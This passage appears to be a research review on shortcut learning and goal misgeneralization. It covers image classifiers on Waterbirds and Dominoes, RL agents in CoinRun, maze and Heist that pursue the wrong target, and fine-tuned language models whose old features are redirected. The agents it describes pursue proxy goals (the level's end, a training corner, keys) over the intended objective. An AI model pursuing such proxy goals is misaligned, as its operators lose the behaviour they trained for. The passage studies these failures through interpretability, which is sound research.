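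The method was less successful on ImageNet, where networks tend to classify by texture and people by shape. When an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified it by shape 21.4 per cent of the time. Refitting the network's last layer on pictures stripped of their usual texture raised this to 34.0 per cent, whereas training a whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4 per cent. The ordinary network therefore encodes some information about shape, but refitting its last layer doesn't make it use shape as much as a network trained entirely on those pictures does.

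### What group DRO improves

Group DRO changes every layer, so its advantage over ordinary training could come from better features or from a last layer that uses the same features better. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by refitting the last layer of networks trained in both ways. On the worst group of Waterbirds, the refit raised ordinary training from 68.8 to 91.1 per cent, while group DRO went from 90.6 to 90 per cent. Group DRO lost its lead, which suggests that it had not learned a better representation of the birds.

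The same held on the other datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays. After refitting, none of the specialized methods beat ordinary training by more than one or two percentage points. The best group DRO networks gained almost nothing from a refit, which suggests that their last layers already weighted the features well. They gained more on the satellite images, but there the refit also had to adapt the network to pictures from later years.

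Group DRO also depends heavily on training settings. Sagawa and colleagues found that under default settings its accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds was only 76.9 per cent. Once a network fits every training picture, its loss is close to zero in all four groups, so there is no worst group left to improve. A much stronger penalty on large weights prevented this and raised accuracy to 84.6 per cent. Izmailov and colleagues found that such penalties, like early stopping, mostly improve the last layer rather than the features beneath it.

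### Networks that ignore the harder feature

Two papers from 2020 had pointed to a different conclusion. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined handwritten digits to small photographs. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half of the image was enough to give the label. They trained four standard networks on these images, then shuffled the photographs among the images so that the photographs no longer matched the labels. The networks' accuracy stayed at 100 per cent and their scores hardly changed. Shuffling the digits instead made the scores useless. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4 per cent accuracy, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

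*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. Shah and colleagues count the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify the examples as well as possible using one feature alone. The fewer the pieces, the simpler the feature. In their experiments on artificial data, networks relied on one simple feature even when 249 more complex ones predicted the label equally well. Networks also relied on a simple feature that was right 95 per cent of the time instead of more complex ones that were always right.

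Like any test of outputs, shuffling doesn't show whether a feature is missing or just unused. A theorem in the same paper comes closer to showing this for a network with one hidden layer of k units, trained on data with one simple feature and one harder feature. During training, each unit's weight on the simple feature grows to about 2/√k, while its weight on the harder feature stays close to its tiny random starting value, so training does not build the harder feature in that network. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because there was no general definition of a feature. They prove the bias more generally for networks with one hidden layer.

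Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used linear probes to test which features trained networks encoded, with untrained networks as the baseline. The images showed objects that varied in shape, texture and colour. Untrained networks already encoded all three to some extent, with colour the easiest to decode and texture the hardest. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, training made colour almost perfectly decodable but partly suppressed shape, which in some layers became harder to decode than before training.

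Their clearest case of a missing feature comes from a network trained on 32-bit strings. Half of each string carried an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract. The other half carried a hard feature that required an exclusive-or and matched the label 90 per cent of the time. Once the easy feature matched the label 80 per cent of the time, the network relied on it more than on the hard one, even though the hard one was more predictive. Probes could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. Non-linear probes did little better, so a weak readout can't explain the result. The network was small, though, and had only 256 training examples.

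### Dominoes and the control that matters

Kirichenko and colleagues used stacked images of this kind, called *Dominoes*, and added the refit that Shah and colleagues had not tried. The top half was always a 0 or a 1 and served as the shortcut. The bottom half determined the label and was a digit (7 or 9), an item of clothing (coat or dress) or a vehicle (car or truck). They trained a small ResNet-20 from random weights, so none of its features came from pretraining.

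When the shortcut matched the label in 95 or 99 per cent of the training images, a refit recovered the core feature almost as well as training on the bottom halves of the images alone. When the shortcut always matched the label, the networks scored 0 per cent on the worst group. A refit still gave high accuracy for digits and clothing, but not for vehicles.

But high accuracy after a refit does not prove that a network learned the core feature from its training images. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top digits only and then refitted their last layers on the complete images. Although these networks had not trained on the core features before the refit, they separated coats from dresses with 92.1 per cent accuracy, and reached 92.5 per cent on the bottom digits and 61.4 per cent on vehicles. General detectors of edges and strokes are presumably enough for the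 easier tasks. When the shortcut was perfect, the original networks clearly beat this control only on the bottom digits, by 99 to 92 per cent. They did about as well as the control on clothing and vehicles, so those two results are no evidence that they had learned the core feature.

In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) found a network that learned part of the core feature. The labels were car, truck, cat and dog, and each photograph came with one of two digits. One digit always accompanied cars and cats, and the other accompanied trucks and dogs. The network could therefore work out the label from the digit and whether the photograph showed a vehicle or an animal, without telling cars from trucks or cats from dogs.

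Du then tested the network on every combination of digit and photograph:

| | Exact label | Vehicle or animal |
|---|---|---|
| Before refitting | 49.24% | 96.83% |
| After refitting the last layer | 68.12% | 97.55% |
| Network trained on the photographs alone | 87.75% | 98.30% |

The network had almost perfectly learned the distinction it needed. When a dog appeared with the cats' digit, the network called it a cat 99 per cent of the time. Refitting closed only about half of the gap in exact labels, so the last layer lacked much of the information that the digit had made unnecessary. Du suggests that some of this information may have disappeared in the middle layers. The refit used only the final activations, so probes at earlier layers would be needed to tell whether the network formed the finer distinctions and later discarded them.

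### When training leaves the core feature unlearned

The strength of the correlation matters most as it approaches 100 per cent. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that the colour predicted the label. With a 95 per cent correlation, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8 to 91.6 per cent, close to the 94.5 per cent of a network trained without the correlation. With a perfect correlation, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 0 to 77.3 per cent.

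Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, explain why a shortcut slows the learning of the core feature. Let p be the share of training examples on which the two features agree. Suppose that part of the network has already learned the shortcut as well as possible, so that it gives probability p to the label the shortcut suggests. Where the features agree, the remaining error is 1 − p, and where they disagree it is p. The average error is

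p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

A network that has learned nothing gives each label a probability of one half and has an error of 1/2. The training signal for the core feature is proportional to the remaining error, so learning the shortcut multiplies that signal by 4p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of training images in which the shortcut matches the label. This factor is 0.19 for a 95 per cent match and 0.04 for a 99 per cent match. With a perfect match it is zero, so the network can learn the core feature only before it has mastered the shortcut.

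An imperfect shortcut therefore delays learning but does not necessarily prevent it. In simulations with unlimited fresh examples, the networks eventually learned the core feature even at a 99 per cent match. With a limited dataset, the delay led to worse results.

Relative complexity determines how early the delay begins, because a network learns a simpler shortcut sooner. Qiu and colleagues found that even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning noticeably. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for which feature a network learns faster at the start. If the strengths of the spurious and core features are βˢ and βᶜ, the shortcut comes first when

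βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ

where α measures how often the shortcut agrees with the label. At α = 0.95 the shortcut needs to be only about 11 per cent stronger than the core feature to win the early race.

Qiu and colleagues also explain why refitting works so well once a network has learned both features. In their artificial data, one group of neurons responded to the shortcut and another to the core feature. The shortcut neurons usually remained after the network had learned the core feature, and refitting reduced their weight in the last layer. In image networks, the researchers refitted the last layer once for each feature and found that few neurons had large weights both times. The two features were therefore mostly separate at the last layer, as refitting requires.

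### Noisy labels

Correlation and complexity don't fully explain the experiment with strings of ones and zeros, where the hard feature was missing even though the shortcut was far from perfect. The hard feature in that experiment was also wrong on one example in ten. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) shows that this kind of noise can determine whether refitting works.

In their mathematical model, the label equals the core feature plus noise of size η_c, and the spurious feature equals the label plus noise of size η_s. A two-layer linear network fits the training data best by dividing its weight between them. The core feature receives the share

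α = η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²)

and the spurious feature receives the rest. (This α is unrelated to the one above.) Consider a network with a single hidden unit, where a refit can only make the unit's output larger or smaller. If the core noise is half the spurious noise, α is 0.8. Restoring the core feature to its full weight means multiplying by 1.25, which raises the spurious weight from 0.2 to 0.25. If the core noise is twice the spurious noise, α is 0.2. Restoring the core feature then means multiplying by 5, and the spurious weight grows from 0.8 to 4. The core feature is still there, but it is mixed with so much of the shortcut that a refit can't separate the two. Ye and colleagues prove related bounds for wider linear networks.

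They also added noise to Waterbirds by flipping labels. After a refit, worst-group accuracy was 95.0 per cent with clean labels and 87.6 per cent with 10 per cent core noise. The best baseline is the ImageNet network that training started from, refitted in the same way. Compared with that network, training on Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 percentage points with clean labels but lowered it by 5.5 points with 10 per cent noise. By this comparison, training with noisy labels damaged the representation as well as the last layer.

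Their remedy, Freeze then Train, protects some of the old features. It uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the activations vary most, without using the labels. It freezes these directions as part of the final representation, trains a second copy of the network to supply the rest, and refits the last layer on both. At 10 per cent noise, this reached 92.4 per cent. Using only the frozen features reached 93.1 per cent, so most of the benefit at that noise level came from keeping features the network already had.

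The original Waterbirds dataset is a favourable case for refitting, because the bird always determines the label while the background sometimes suggests the wrong one. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls this setup one of the most canonical in research on spurious correlations. Labels outside benchmarks are often noisier, so refitting may well work less often there than benchmark results suggest.

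### How much comes from pretraining

Pretraining complicates the Waterbirds result more than anything else. Izmailov and colleagues took an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds, fitted only a last layer, and got 88.2 per cent accuracy on the worst group. Training the rest of the network on Waterbirds as well raised this only to 92.9 per cent. For ConvNeXt Large, a bigger network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, the figures were 94 and 94.3 per cent. The labels in that larger version include many of the Waterbirds species, so the network had already learned most of what the task required.

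When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds without pretraining, it reached only 53.9 per cent after refitting. On CelebA, which has more than 160,000 training pictures, the same procedure reached 85.0 per cent, close to the 88.3 per cent with pretraining. Waterbirds has only a few thousand training pictures, which are probably not enough to learn about birds from scratch, with or without a shortcut.

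Waterbirds is therefore good evidence that further training on a shortcut usually leaves an existing feature intact, but much weaker evidence that a network would learn the feature while a shortcut is available. CelebA and the imperfect Dominoes are better evidence for that, because networks trained on them from random weights still learned the core feature.

Stronger pretrained networks generally had better features to reweight. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, and those with higher average accuracy tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after a refit. The highest worst-group accuracy was 97.2 per cent on Waterbirds and 92.2 per cent on CelebA. This pattern did not hold for chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the shortcut was the drain that doctors insert to treat it. Refitting often brought little improvement there,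 which the researchers take as a sign that the networks already weighted their features correctly.

Large models still take shortcuts despite having better features. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 124 spurious patterns from realistic pictures. Even the best models of the time often relied on these patterns. Fine-tuning on artificial examples helped with patterns that were not in the fine-tuning data, though it reduced the models' overall performance. We would expect this improvement on new patterns if the models already encoded the relevant objects and learned to use them more. The benchmark can't confirm this explanation because it scores only the models' answers.

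## What goes on inside game-playing agents that pursue the wrong goal?

An agent that plays a video game from its screen is an image network that outputs actions instead of labels, so it can take the same kinds of shortcut as a classifier. The best-studied agent was trained to find cheese in a maze. Its middle layers track the cheese, but it often runs to the corner where the cheese was during training, so the failure looks mostly like a routing failure. The evidence is weaker for the CoinRun agent that runs past its coin, and there is only behavioural evidence for agents that follow colour instead of shape.

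### Moving the coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues used Procgen, a collection of simple games with randomly generated levels. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the coin. The agents trained on 100,000 levels with different layouts, but the coin was always against a wall at the far right.

When 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents missed displaced coins much less often. Even agents trained without displaced coins missed them slightly less often than they would have if the coins had been invisible, so the coin may have had a small effect on their behaviour. The 2 per cent result doesn't show what the original agents encoded, because the researchers trained new agents on the mixed levels instead of retraining the old ones.

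In the maze game, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, and the agent kept going there after the researchers moved it. They then trained more agents with the cheese anywhere in a square region around that corner. These agents continued to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which a share of the training levels had cheese near the corner but not necessarily in it. Agents trained on randomly drawn levels did badly whatever the size of the region. Methods that choose levels adaptively gave more weight to the informative ones, which sometimes reduced the failure.

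### Does the CoinRun agent detect the coin?

Before anyone moved the coin, *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) had examined a CoinRun agent using *attribution*, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output. The output in question was the value V, the network's estimate of its future reward. The contribution of feature k is roughly

a_k(x) × ∂V/∂a_k

or how strongly the feature fires times how much V responds to it. The researchers reduced the activations of one middle layer to a few directions and looked at the image patches that activated each direction most. One direction picked out coins, and coins raised the value. At one point a curved yellow-brown shape in the background raised it from 95 to 98 per cent, apparently because the network mistook it for a coin.

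They also edited the weights to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. The share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, with no measurable effect on its other abilities. But when they made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited agent, it lost 32.20 per cent of levels to them. The network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws, and it could have had other ways to detect coins too.

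jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, ran this published agent on levels with displaced coins, and it ignored them just as their own agent did. An agent can thus have a coin feature that raises its value estimate and still run past the coin. When they repeated the attribution analysis on the altered levels, however, the coin generally received no positive attribution. No direction detected coins alone any more, and several mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground. They called these results "somewhat inconclusive".

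Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote *Understanding RL Vision*, agreed in a comment on the researchers' post that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he objected to the attribution analysis on several grounds. The agent had trained on the original CoinRun, whereas the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the squares that display the agent's speed. The test images therefore differed more from the training images than the researchers may have realized. The researchers had also used the altered levels both to choose the directions and to measure attribution, so a coin direction with a weak effect might not have been selected. And the patches that activate a direction most can all contain coins even if the direction gives coins only a small weight.

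Hilton also distinguished two reasons attribution could fall on displaced coins, which bears directly on routing. Attribution is the product of how strongly a feature fires and how strongly the value function responds to it, so the coin feature may fire less (a firing change) or the value function may respond less to it (a readout change). Hilton thought the cause was probably a mixture of the two and suggested checking.

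In their later paper, Langosco and colleagues compared the value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also computed the gradient of the value with respect to each pixel, and the end wall stood out in the gradients at least as much as the coin. They acknowledge that the coin might still matter somewhat.

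An *actor* picks the agent's actions, and a separate *critic* estimates value. Both are output stages on top of the same convolutional layers. To separate them, the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor kept moving the agent right, through the wall, all 114 times it got there. Since both stages receive the same activations, the difference must come from how each one uses them. Attribution for the critic is therefore weak evidence about the actor. Fitting a linear readout of the coin's position would be a better test of what the shared layers encode.

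### Cheese channels in the maze agent

The evidence about the maze agent is more direct. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of 15 agents that Langosco's team had trained, each with the cheese in a different-sized region of the top-right corner. In this agent's training levels, the cheese could be on any free square in a 5-by-5 region. Going to the corner brought the agent close, but it still had to locate the cheese to finish, so learning a cheese feature would have helped. Such a feature would have helped little or not at all for the agents trained with 1-by-1 and 2-by-2 regions, and those agents never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5-by-5 region. They may lack the feature, though their behaviour alone can't establish that.

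The researchers first asked whether they could predict which way the agent would go. They collected about 5,000 mazes with a *decision square*, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression on three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner;
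- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The on-screen distance to the cheese helped predict the agent's choice between cheese and corner even when the regression accounted for the number of steps. An agent whose only goal was to reach the cheese quickly would respond only to the number of steps, so being close to the cheese on the screen seems to trigger the pursuit. The choice therefore depends at least partly on the maze.

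A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels by eye and found 11 with high values where the cheese was. They tested these by *resampling*, a form of activation patching that replaces the channels' values with those from another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the agent's most likely action at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases when the second maze had its cheese elsewhere, but in only 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The changes in the second case suggest that the channels also carry some other information.

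A control experiment gave a weaker result. It measured the average change in action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes:

| Resampled channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the cheese position changed, as they should, but the researchers had expected a bigger difference. They note that the same average could come from many trivial changes or from a few at decisive squares.

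The best evidence for a routing failure comes from individual mazes. The agent went to the cheese's location in the resampled activations when that location was near the corner, but ignored it when it was far away. The activations still contained the distant location, but the later layers didn't act on it. Because the resampled values came from real mazes, this test is less likely than most steering to have used a normally inactive pathway.

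Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, as if there were cheese at the corresponding spot. To measure success, they took the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the t steps of the shortest path to the target:

P = (π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. On 13-by-13 mazes the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55, and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. The agent was harder to redirect to places far from its usual path to the corner, and it sometimes ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network probably has further cheese circuits that the researchers did not find.

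They also computed a "cheese vector", the activations with cheese in the maze minus the activations without it. Subtracting this vector often made the agent behave as if there were no cheese, but adding it did not make the agent pursue cheese more. If the cheese signal were just too faint, strengthening it should have helped, so its failure to help also suggests a problem further along in the network.

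Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, inspected the early layers of a maze agent from the same project. They found channels for walls, paths and the mouse that represents the agent, but none for the cheese. They considered two explanations: the agent never needed to recognize cheese, or it does so only in deeper layers. The channels that Mini and colleagues found support the second explanation.

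### Channel 121 and the push to go up

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* examines the last convolutional layer of the same agent. It compares two mazes that differ by a single wall, which determines whether the path to the cheese leads up or right. Channel 121's activations added up to 36.7 in one maze and 1.9 in the other. A high total usually meant that the agent should go up.

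The next table covers only decision squares where the total was above 30, with 1,000 mazes of each kind:

| | Cheese in the training region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese is up, agent goes up | 99.5% | 34.7% |
| Cheese is up, agent goes another way | 0% | 4.4% |
| Corner is up, agent goes up | 0.2% | 60.4% |
| Corner is up, agent goes another way | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The later layers responded to the channel in almost the same way in both sets, and the agent went up at least 95 per cent of the time. Going up nearly always led to the cheese when the cheese was in the training region, but usually led to the corner when it was elsewhere. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because decision squares tend to be closer to the cheese when it is in the training region.

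To test whether the channel causes the behaviour, researchers set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The share in which the agent found the cheese rose from 40 to 52 per cent. Of all the mazes, 15.7 per cent changed from failure to success and 3.5 per cent from success to failure. This isn't a general repair, since reaching the bottom-right corner rarely requires going up. Channel 73 did much the same for "right", and many other channels also carried directions.

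How to classify this failure depends on what channel 121 encodes. If it encodes "the cheese is up", this is a firing error, because the channel fires on the wrong inputs when the cheese moves. If it encodes "go up", the channel still works as before, and the error is in the earlier layers that activate it for the path to the corner. Either way, the network has information about the cheese halfway through, but the corner outweighs it before the final layers.

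The proposed explanation is that several components each push for an action, and the agent takes the action with the strongest total push. The write-up's "wild guess" is that the agent first learned to go to the corner and then began to learn about cheese, but training ended before it had entirely unlearned the first goal. Behaviour in a different maze game makes this guess more plausible. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes, most of them on one object and then on another. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for colours and shapes that the second goal did not have.

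### One set of channels for several targets

Agents can also pursue something that was only a means to the reward. In Langosco and colleagues' Keys and Chests game, keys open chests, and only opening a chest earns reward. The agent trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

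An agent trained on Heist, another Procgen game, behaves similarly. It normally has to collect blue, green and red keys, in that order, to open the locks on the way to a gem. In a cross-shaped maze with no locks, it could have gone straight to the gem, but it went for the blue key first 93 per cent of the time.

This agent has no separate channel for each target, unlike the maze agent, which has channels that track the cheese. When researchers put different objects at the end of the same corridor, the same channels responded in nearly the same pattern over time, with correlations averaging 0.93 to 0.96 in the two layers they compared. The strength of the activations differed between objects. A linear probe on the third convolutional layer could still identify the agent's current target with 99.3 per cent accuracy.

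If strength encodes the target, adding the same number c to every activation in a layer should change which target the agent pursues:

h′ = h + c(1, 1, …, 1)

With an offset of c = +4.8 in the fourth convolutional layer, the agent went for the green key first 94 per cent of the time. With c = −5.8, it chose the red key in 52 per cent of trials. The agent could still navigate the maze, so the offset had mostly changed its target rather than its abilities.

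The likely reason is that strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 at the end, as the agent collected the keys. A positive offset makes the activations resemble those of a later stage, after the blue key is gone. This doesn't explain why a negative offset leads to the red key.

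The offset pushes activations outside their normal range, so it may work through a pathway that the agent does not use when it chooses its own target. Experiments that changed one channel at a single spot have the same problem, because most of the successful ones needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. A safer test was to zero the activations in three arms of the maze, since zero is a normal value. The agent then went to the remaining arm every time. But this blocked regions regardless of which object they contained, so it is better evidence that the network marks places to visit than that activation strength identifies the object. Most of the results also come from one checkpoint of one small network.

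### Colour, shape and moving right

Some other agents may never have formed the intended feature. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102), excluding trials where the red line blocked the way. The agent may have learned to detect yellow and learned nothing about lines.

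Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the image for the network made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They then trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze that removed this and other differences. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

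Their explanation is that an agent receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green. On a black background, the objects look like this:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent that learned to find the goal through the green channel can't detect the red line, so it goes to the yellow gem, while one that uses the red channel can't detect the green line. Which channel an agent uses is arbitrary and can change with the random seed. Channel use accounts for only part of the behaviour. Among agents trained on a black background, preference for green over red lines explained 56 per cent of the variation in how much they preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

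These agents could have a shape feature even if the channel explanation is correct. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents using the green channel are the ones that preferred the green line to the yellow gem. Both objects are visible in that channel, so the agents may have used shape to choose between them. The obvious next step would be to probe for shape, with an untrained network as the baseline, as in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments.

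Agents do not always favour colour. Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest. The two experiments used different objects and image sizes, so neither result is likely to apply to agents in general.

Training on few levels can also leave an agent without useful features. *Understanding RL Vision* examined CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels, and the features it found focused on irrelevant background objects. These agents completed 62 to 64 per cent of new levels, compared with about 99 per cent for agents trained on 100,000 levels. The paper suggests that interpretable features form for whatever varies in training, but calls this hypothesis "highly unproven". If it is correct, an agent that never meets another yellow object would have little pressure to learn the shape of a yellow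 line.

The CoinRun agent raises a different difficulty, because its goal may not correspond to any object. jbkjr and Langosco call "move right" an *action space proxy*, meaning a rule about which action to take that does not depend on recognizing a particular thing. The agent that ran through the end wall fits this description. In the simplest version, the network adds a constant to its score for moving right:

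score(right) = w·h(x) + b

A large b makes the agent go right by default, whatever features h(x) contains. An auditor who searched the activations for a "wrong goal" feature would find nothing, because the preference is in the readout. But the network could still encode the coin, so the agent's reliance on an action-based proxy is not evidence that the intended feature is missing.

The original post put the maze agent in the same category, but it fits less well there. In one maze, Trim and Grayston's agent could go up or go left towards the corner, and it went left with 96 per cent probability. It must have been using the layout of the maze to reach a place, rather than just repeating "up" and "right".

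### From mazes to larger models

Larger models that control robots show the same pattern of encoding the right target and pursuing another. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four such models by changing the instruction to name a different object within reach while keeping the scene the same. In simulation, the models went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials and the newly named one in 0.5 to 13.0 per cent. Two of the models behaved similarly on real robots.

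Linear probes could still recover the newly named object from the models' activations. The instruction also affected performance. When the researchers replaced it with a random sentence, one model's success rate on the original task fell from 98.2 to 64.9 per cent. But the words of the instruction contributed little to the choice of action compared with the image, and attention could stay on the old object. Fine-tuning had also changed the representation, so that activations clustered more by scene than by object, but it had not removed the information about the target.

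*Interpretability in Action* (2024) reports that VPT, an agent that plays Minecraft, attacked a villager standing still under tree leaves, apparently because it mistook the villager for a tree trunk. This looks like the opposite kind of routing error, in which an existing feature (here, one for trees) fires on the wrong thing, although the behaviour alone can't confirm it.

The maze study is the strongest evidence that an agent can encode the intended goal and still pursue another, but it concerns one network whose training required it to locate the cheese. The network was also convolutional, which made it easier to study. Its channels keep the layout of the image, so researchers could find the cheese's position in a channel and change it by editing one activation. A language model's activations have no such layout. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language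 Model Agents* (2026) examined a language model that moved through a grid towards a goal. The model encoded its own position and the goal's only roughly and non-linearly, so a linear probe could miss information that the model has. When the model reasoned before acting, its activations shifted from these spatial cues towards the choice of the next action, so a probe's result may also depend on when researchers apply it.

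Language models also differ from these game-playing agents in their training history. The maze agent started from random weights, so it had to form any cheese feature while it was learning to go to the corner. A language model usually enters fine-tuning with many concepts from earlier training, so a new fault can involve many more existing features. Researchers can also compare the fine-tuned model with the earlier one, which they could not do with the game-playing agents.

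## Does fine-tuning a language model redirect old features?

Fine-tuning mostly redirects old features in the cases that researchers have examined most closely. The fine-tuned model keeps nearly all of the original model's features, but its behaviour changes because some of them fire on different inputs or because later layers respond to them differently. Most of this evidence comes from narrow tasks and from models with fewer than ten billion weights. Long runs of reinforcement learning may be an exception.

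### Wrappers around old abilities

In 2024 Jain and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning gives a model new abilities, deletes old ones or only changes how the model uses them. This is hard to study in a large language model because nobody has a full list of what it can do, so they built small transformers with known abilities. They made some with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into a transformer's weights, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar.

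An old ability is *strongly relevant* to a new task if some transformation of its output gives the right answer on every input the task could include. It is *weakly relevant* if the transformation works only on the fine-tuning examples. For example, if the task is to continue a story in the same mood, recognizing sentiment is strongly relevant. Recognizing negative words is weakly relevant, because such words often accompany a negative mood but don't determine it. A weakly relevant ability therefore extracts a spurious feature, and a model that relies on it has learned a shortcut.

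Their main task, Counter, makes this concrete. A model that can already count the letter a in a string learns to count the letter b instead, but in the fine-tuning strings the two counts always differ by a constant q:

count of b = count of a + q

The model can get every training example right by counting a's as before and adding q. If q is 1, it correctly answers 5 for a string with four a's and five b's, but it also answers 5 for a string with four a's and two b's, where the correct answer is 2. Jain and colleagues call the added step a *wrapper*. Here it counts as a readout change, because the count of a's is still in the activations and later layers do something new with it.

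Whether a model took this shortcut depended on its earlier training. The grammar models had all been trained to count, but b was the letter to count in 0.1 per cent of the examples for some models and in 10 or 30 per cent for others. Models that had seen few examples with b generally did well only where the correlation held. Those that had seen more learned to count b properly, provided that some of the fine-tuning strings broke the correlation.

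Jain and colleagues then tested whether the ability to count a had survived in the models with little practice on b:

- **Pruning.** They deleted the neurons whose removal most improved performance on the old task. After 5 to 15 deletions the model could count a again, and it became correspondingly worse at the new task.
- **Probing.** Linear probes could usually recover the count of a from the fine-tuned model about as well as from the original.
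- **Reverse fine-tuning.** They trained the model on the old task again and measured how quickly it recovered. It took about 3,000 steps, compared with 100 to 1,000 steps for models that had practised b more.

For comparison, a model that had first learned to count b and then trained on a needed 4,500 steps. Recovery in 3,000 steps is only somewhat faster, and this is the case most like misgeneralization. The results also depend on gentle fine-tuning, with learning rates (the size of each correction to the weights) of a tenth and a hundredth of the pretraining rate. At the higher of these rates, probes recovered the old count less accurately from the models with little practice on b.

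A second experiment used small language models that write children's stories. The researchers fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the fine-tuning method that suppressed twists most and for a model never trained on stories with twists.

| | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
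|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in earlier training | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The models that had once written twists relearned faster from the same starting point. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of a sixteenth, which suggests samples of about 16 stories, so the individual figures are rough.

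### Old features on new inputs

A wrapper changes what later layers do with a feature. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) looked instead for changes in how features fire, using six pairs of language models with 2 to 9 billion weights. Each pair consisted of a *base model*, trained only to predict text, and a *chat model*, the same model after fine-tuning to follow instructions and decline harmful requests.

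They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the base models and used them to reconstruct the chat models' activations. The SAEs should have done badly if fine-tuning had added many new directions, but moving from the base model to the chat model added only 2 to 3 per cent to the unexplained variance, less than the roughly 5 per cent added by moving from web text to conversations. SAEs trained on the chat models themselves did about 9 per cent better than the transferred ones. The true gap may be larger, because the chat SAEs had only a quarter as much training data.

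The base dictionaries might have worked simply because fine-tuning hardly changed the activations. To check, the researchers ran both models on the same text and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, between 13 and 17 per cent of the total at the typical model's three test layers. On these tokens they compared two errors:

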